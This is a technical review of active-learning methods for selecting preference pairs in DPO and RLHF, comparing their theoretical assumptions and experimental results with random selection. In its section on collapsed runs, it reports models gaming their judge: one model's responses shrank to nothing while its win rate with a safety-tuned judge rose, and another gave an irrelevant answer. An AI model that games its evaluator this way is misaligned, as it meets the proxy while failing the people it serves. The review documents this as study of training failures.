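*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, by Kveton and colleagues, applies optimal design to DPO. It assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is linear in fixed last-layer features, apart from a constant for each prompt. The DPO logit, which is the difference in implicit reward inside the sigmoid, is then linear in the unknown weights. Kveton and colleagues choose pairs by D-optimal design, which maximizes the determinant of the information matrix and so shrinks the volume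 of the confidence region for the weights. They prove that the errors in the estimated logits shrink as labels accumulate, whereas Proposition 1 bounds an estimation error without showing that it falls. The proof needs fixed features, so it doesn't cover a model whose lower layers are also being trained.

Shen, Sun and Ton's *Active Reward Modeling* uses Fisher information in training a reward model, not a policy. Fisher information measures how precisely the weights can be estimated from a label. For a pair with last-layer feature difference z, it is σ′(z·θ)zz^⊤, the same term that APO adds to H. Classical statistics shows that the inverse of the total Fisher information approximates the covariance of the estimated weights when there are many labels, the features are fixed and the Bradley-Terry model is correct. This approximation doesn't bound the error after a given number of labels or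 the reward lost by a policy.

### Using a score outside the setting of its proof

Lin and colleagues defend the step from wide networks to transformers by saying that their assumptions fit existing theory and that ActiveDPO's strong results corroborate them. A reasonable argument for this step is that a simple setting with a proof can expose a bad score. Entropy selection fails there because it can keep labelling G pairs while the policy stays wrong on B. In a linear model, the gradients are the features, so ActiveDPO's score without the scaling is the same as APO's width under V, and selection would move on to B after a label or two. A rule that tracks what the labels have covered is more likely to work in a large model than one that ignores them.

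A proof can also be about the wrong goal. Melikidze and colleagues tested three dueling bandit rules that had guarantees for other tasks, and all three did worse than random selection after DPO. Good experimental results are evidence for a score whether or not it has a proof. If they can justify using ActiveDPO outside the setting its proposition covers, they can also justify Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule, which has no proposition.

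### The assumptions side by side

Most of the proofs also assume a single judge, or judges who all share one reward. Suppose half the judges prefer A to B and B to C by a reward difference of 3 each, and the other half have no preference. A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these two figures predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 75%. APO-Gen can handle this case if the mix of judges is stable and each prompt has a response that no other response beats more than half the time.

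The table describes the theoretical versions of the methods, not the versions researchers run. Exact optimisation means the learner finds the best fit to the labels, not just a point reached after a few gradient steps.

| Method | Linear reward | Frozen features | Bradley-Terry labels | Single judge | Exact optimisation | What the theory bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Borda | No | Yes, a fixed kernel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward lost at the worst prompt |
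| APO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward lost at the worst prompt |
| APO-Gen | No | No, but the class of functions must be small | No | No | Yes | Win probability lost at the worst prompt |
| Zhao and Jun | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Labels needed to rank every pair correctly |
| ActiveDPO | No | Nearly, through extreme width | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a penalty on the weights | Error of a reward difference, given its score |
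| APPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total reward lost and number of labels |
| Kveton and colleagues | Yes, through a log-linear policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Error of the DPO logits |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, in the last layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing for a fixed number of labels |

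## Do these methods beat random selection in experiments?

Some of these methods beat random selection, but the gains often disappear when the model, the judge or the pool of pairs changes. Most of the favourable results also come from papers that propose the winning method. Oh and colleagues, who did not propose a method of their own, re-tested Muldrew and colleagues' heuristic on newer models and found that it usually did slightly worse than random selection.

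### The 2026 re-test

Oh and colleagues tested the hybrid rule, which filters prompts by entropy and then picks the largest margins. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on good responses before preference training. They then ran online DPO, in which the current model writes new responses for every batch of prompts. Runs with the same model and judge differed only in the selection rule.

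The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations and from UltraFeedback. Six proxy judges replaced human labellers. Three were open reward models: the weak DeBERTa, the much stronger Skywork, and Beaver, which specialises in safety. The other three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained model with its starting version.

Training can raise a model's win rate with the judge while making the model worse at other tasks, so Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows 7 of their 27 comparisons. Each win rate is an average over three random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

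| Prompts, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, hybrid | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 ± 0.012 | 0.664 ± 0.010 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.855 ± 0.029 | 0.785 ± 0.052 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.609 ± 0.032 | 0.615 ± 0.017 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
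| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 ± 0.027 | 0.720 ± 0.019 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 ± 0.001 | 0.490 ± 0.009 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.549 ± 0.199 | 0.759 ± 0.202 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.807 ± 0.020 | 0.439 ± 0.341 | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, and the hybrid in the other 10. The median difference was 1.6 percentage points in favour of random selection. With the GPT-5 judges, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On UltraFeedback with GPT-5 as the judge, the model trained on the hybrid's choices beat its own starting version only 49% of the time, so it gained nothing from the labels.

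Five of the hybrid's ten leads were 3 points or less. In the other five, random selection's win rates varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 or more.

### Runs that collapsed

These large variations come mostly from training runs that went badly wrong. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs with Beaver as the judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. A loss of 28 points in one of the three runs and almost nothing in the other two would give roughly these figures.

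Oh and colleagues looked at what such models write. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response length fell from 206 characters to zero after 500 training steps, while the win rate rose above 70%. An empty response is harmless, which may be why a judge trained for safety preferred it. When asked what naphthalene does, another model, trained with DeBERTa, responded with a remark about an election.

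The hybrid avoided several of these collapses. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, it left average benchmark scores almost unchanged with both Beaver and DeBERTa, while random selection lowered them by 10 to 12 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that the hybrid may make training more stable in fragile settings, even though it doesn't save labels.

But the hybrid doesn't always prevent collapse. In the last row of the table, it lost 9 points of benchmark accuracy where random selection lost none. With Skywork on UltraFeedback, both rules lost more than 9 points on two of the three models. A developer worried about collapse could also use a better judge, since neither rule lost any benchmark accuracy on harmlessness when GPT-5-mini supplied the labels.

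### Why the hybrid might do worse

Oh and colleagues suggest that selection helps little because pre-training already gives modern models most of what they need. Preference training then mainly adjusts their style, and their responses are varied enough that random pairs are sufficient for this. This is a hypothesis, and it would explain a tie with random selection better than a 19-point loss.

The gradient weight offers another explanation. Once a model mostly agrees with its judge, the hybrid uses most of its labels on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while random selection still includes some that the model ranks incorrectly.

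The number of labels may also affect the results. Muldrew and colleagues found gains of a few points with at most 768 labels. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps on batches of 64 pairs and used each pair for four updates, which implies about 10,000 labels. A rule that helps only while the model's rankings are poor could look good in the smaller experiment and bad in the larger one.

The paper acknowledges that its experiment included no model above 7 billion parameters, only one selection rule, and no tasks such as programming or long reasoning. It also leaves open whether the result would hold above 70 billion parameters. The experiment is strong evidence against using the hybrid by default, but it did not test APO, ActiveDPO or any other method that tracks what the labels have covered.

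### APO against random selection

Das and colleagues report a much larger advantage for APO. Their film-review experiment used GPT-2 and a pool of 5,000 pairs of review continuations, and a sentiment classifier decided which continuation in each pair was more positive. APO produced a more accurate reward model with 250 labels (5% of the pool) than random selection did with 2,000 (40%).

They then trained a language model with each kind of reward model. The one using 500 labels chosen by APO beat the one using 2,000 random labels in 60% of comparisons. The judge in this experiment was a classifier that always preferred the response with the higher score, so it never contradicted itself. People sometimes do, so APO might not reduce the number of labels needed as much when humans provide them.

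Their other experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. Das and colleagues first scored the existing responses with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and sorted the pairs by how far the preferred response was ahead. They then built a training set of 8,000 pairs:

| Reward difference | Pairs available | Pairs in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 (43%) | 4,500 (56%) |
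| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 (38%) | 2,500 (31%) |
| More than 3 | about 3,300 (19%) | 1,000 (13%) |

This set has a larger share of near-ties than the collection it came from. Das and colleagues acknowledge that random selection is more likely to hurt performance here, and that the set highlights the value of careful selection. The three groups also exclude pairs where the reward model rated the rejected response more than 1 point higher than the chosen one, so the set contains fewer labels that contradict the reward model.

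APO doesn't detect near-ties, because its width depends only on the features. But two responses with almost the same features have a small width, so APO would tend to avoid near-ties between similar responses.

On this set, APO's reward model was more accurate than the one from random selection at budgets of up to 4,000 labels. After 2,000 labels each, the language model trained with APO beat the one trained with random selection in 60% of comparisons on 2,000 test prompts. The same reward model that had sorted the training pairs decided these comparisons. With that many prompts, the choice of test prompts is very unlikely to explain the 60:40 result, but another training run might give a different figure.

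Random selection is the only baseline in Das and colleagues' main experiments. An appendix also compares APO with Mehta and colleagues' AE-DPO on the film reviews, where APO had the higher win rate against the starting model. Das and colleagues did not test Muldrew and colleagues' heuristic, although their abstract criticises it for lacking a guarantee. Their experiments therefore support APO over random selection but don't show whether it beats that heuristic.

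### ActiveDPO, APO and the heuristic side by side

*ActiveDPO* includes the missing comparison. Lin and colleagues tested random selection, APO, the heuristic and their own method on Reddit summaries and on WebGPT, a dataset of questions that need long answers. In the runs with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B, an existing reward model for each dataset labelled the pairs and also scored the trained models' responses to 100 prompts.

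ActiveDPO's models earned the highest average reward on both datasets. The heuristic did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, and APO's results were inconsistent. Lin and colleagues also measured win rates against the starting model. By that measure, ActiveDPO's lead was less consistent and appeared mainly in the last few rounds.

The test of APO was not quite fair because the other methods chose from new responses that the model wrote in each round, while APO kept using the original ones, as in its published algorithm. A weak result for APO could therefore come from its selection rule or from its old responses. Lin and colleagues blame its assumption of a linear reward, but this experiment doesn't rule out the effect of the old responses.

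The paper explains the heuristic's results on Llama-2-7B by saying that the model's rankings improve, which leaves fewer mistakes to find among the pairs with large margins. This fits the later decline, but not the good result in the first round, when every margin is still zero. The entropy filter or luck must have produced that result.

A smaller experiment suggests that the best data depends on the model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both resulting models on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one model and the worst for the other. A selection method that works well for one model could therefore choose poor data for another, which may help explain why the heuristic did well on Gemma-2B and badly on Llama-2-7B.

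### CoAct on a weaker and a stronger model

Xu and colleagues compared CoAct with random selection and three uncertainty rules on problems with definite answers. The margin and hybrid rules they tested are the reversed versions, which favour the *smallest* margins. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after four rounds of 300 labels.

| Model and test | Before training | Random | Entropy | Smallest margin | Reversed hybrid | CoAct |
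|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
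| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct scored highest in every row, partly because of its self-labelled pairs, so the other columns are a better test of selection. Entropy beat random selection in five of the six rows, usually by less than 2 points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for stronger models, which benefit from more data however it is chosen. The mathematics results support this. On school mathematics, the reversed hybrid beat random selection by 4.8 points with Llama3-8B but by only 1.0 with Qwen3-4B, which had little room to improve. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B, random selection beat all three uncertainty rules.

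On the physics test, by contrast, the reversed hybrid's lead over random selection was larger with the stronger model, at 8.4 points with Qwen3-4B and 5.3 with Llama3-8B. But the test is so small that the 8.4-point lead amounts to about 13 problems.

The judge, GPT-5, could see the correct answers, so its labels were probably less noisy than opinions about style or tone would be. The experiment doesn't compare the heuristics with APO, ActiveDPO or any other method that has a theoretical result supporting its score.

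### Exploration at a larger scale

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its algorithm matched the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000. The algorithm updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found in 2024 that exploration guided by uncertainty could significantly improve reward models, but they kept the language model fixed.

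They compared four versions of RLHF:

- *Offline.* This is the usual two-stage training, with all the responses written by the starting model.
- *Periodic.* The process restarts every 25,600 labels, with new responses from the latest model.
- *Online.* The reward model and the language model both change after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, and the judge compares a random two.
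- *Information-directed.* This adds an estimate of reward uncertainty to the online version and uses it to decide which responses the judge compares. The estimate comes from an ensemble of small networks on top of the reward model.

The information-directed version's tenfold saving is measured against the offline version, so it includes the benefit of new responses and constant updates as well as the benefit of choosing informative comparisons. The online version also has new responses and constant updates but picks its two responses at random, so only the information-directed version's lead over the online version is evidence that selection works.

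Another part of the gain comes from a change that prevents collapse. Models trained with online RLHF usually improve for a while and then get much worse, as some of Oh and colleagues' models did. Without this change, the training signal for a response is p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats its rival. If p is 0.6, the response gets a signal of +0.1 and its rival gets −0.1.

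Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. For example, a nudge of 0.05 would make the signals +0.15 and −0.05, so the update would raise the better response's probability more strongly than it lowered the worse one's. Other remedies slowed learning, but the nudge prevented the decline without doing so. They also tried training the language model without a reward model, as DPO does, but these versions were not competitive with online RLHF.

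A simulator, rather than people, labelled the data in the experiment. It estimated the reward of each response using a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It then chose between the two responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The labels were noisy, like human labels, but they fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which people's choices may not. The same simulator scored the final models on 1,000 new prompts.

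Asghari and colleagues also expect a thousandfold gain at larger budgets, where 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. They extrapolate this from experiments with 200,000 training prompts, extending the offline curve to 5,000 times that number. The algorithm collects a label for every prompt it receives, so the experiment is evidence about choosing responses, not prompts.

### Why the results conflict

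Some papers report how much a method improves performance, while others report how many labels it saves, and a small improvement can correspond to a large saving. Suppose a reward model's accuracy rises by half a point each time the developer doubles the number of random labels. A method that leads random selection by 1.5 points then needs only an eighth of the labels to reach the same accuracy. The eightfold saving Das and colleagues report on film reviews may therefore be closer than it seems to the few points of win rate Muldrew and colleagues report.

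A better reward model also doesn't always produce a better language model. Zhao and Jun improved the prediction of preferences on real data, as did Melo and colleagues, but neither group trained a language model on the labels it selected. The negative result from Oh and colleagues doesn't contradict those findings, because it comes from measuring the language model itself.

The share of useful pairs in the pool limits how many labels any selection method can save. If a fifth of the pairs are useful, and equally so, a perfect selection rule needs a fifth as many labels as random selection. If four fifths are useful, it can save at most 20% of the labels. Das and colleagues added near-ties to the pool, which made selection more valuable. When a model writes varied responses to sensible prompts, there may be little to filter out.

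The number of responses per prompt also matters. Three responses, as in *ActiveDPO*, give only 3 possible pairs, while the 16 in Asghari and colleagues' algorithm give 120. But having many responses isn't enough. In ActiveUltraFeedback, InfoMax had 30 to choose from and still did worse than random selection after DPO.

Oh and colleagues' point about new responses doesn't fully explain the differing results. If selection helped only with fixed pairs, we would not expect what the other experiments found, which was no benefit on Gleave and Irving's fixed pool of Reddit summaries and a benefit with Muldrew and colleagues' newly written responses. Model strength isn't a complete explanation either, because ActiveUltraFeedback produced large gains for an 8-billion-parameter model. That method estimates rewards with a separate ensemble, so its success is not evidence for selecting by generation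 uncertainty.

Changing the judge can reverse the result. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, the hybrid led random selection by 21 points when Beaver was the judge and trailed it by 3 when GPT-5-mini was. Judges also differ in how noisy they are, and selection can save far more labels when the judge's answers are reliable. None of the experiments in this section involved paying people for new labels, so they don't show how much money a developer would save on human labellers.

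Small gains are hard to detect with few repeat runs. If win rates vary by 3 points between seeds, as they did in many of Oh and colleagues' stable settings, three runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule led random selection by 2.6 points on average, and detecting a gain of that size would take about 11 runs per method. The hybrid's 21-point lead with Gemma-2B and Beaver is only 1.3 standard errors because the runs varied so much. Its 19-point loss with Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-5-mini is about 20 standard errors, so variation between seeds is not a plausible explanation.

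### When computing costs matter

Papers also differ in whether they count computing time. Oh and colleagues count it, and it is one of their main objections to the hybrid. On an Nvidia H200 chip, one cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 180.93 seconds with the hybrid and 8.95 seconds with random selection. *ActiveDPO* also needs a lot of computation, because it calculates a gradient for each of 3,000 responses to choose 50 pairs, which is 60 gradients per label.

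A twentyfold slowdown is serious if the judge is a cheap program, but much less so if the judge is a person. At an assumed price of $4 per hour for the chip, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per batch of 64 labels, or 0.3 cents per label. If a human label cost $1, the hybrid would pay for itself by saving even 1% of the labels.

This calculation would be less favourable for larger models, and it assumes that selection saves some labels. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5 judges, random selection produced models with higher win rates from the same number of labels, so the hybrid would have been a poor choice even if it had needed no extra computation.
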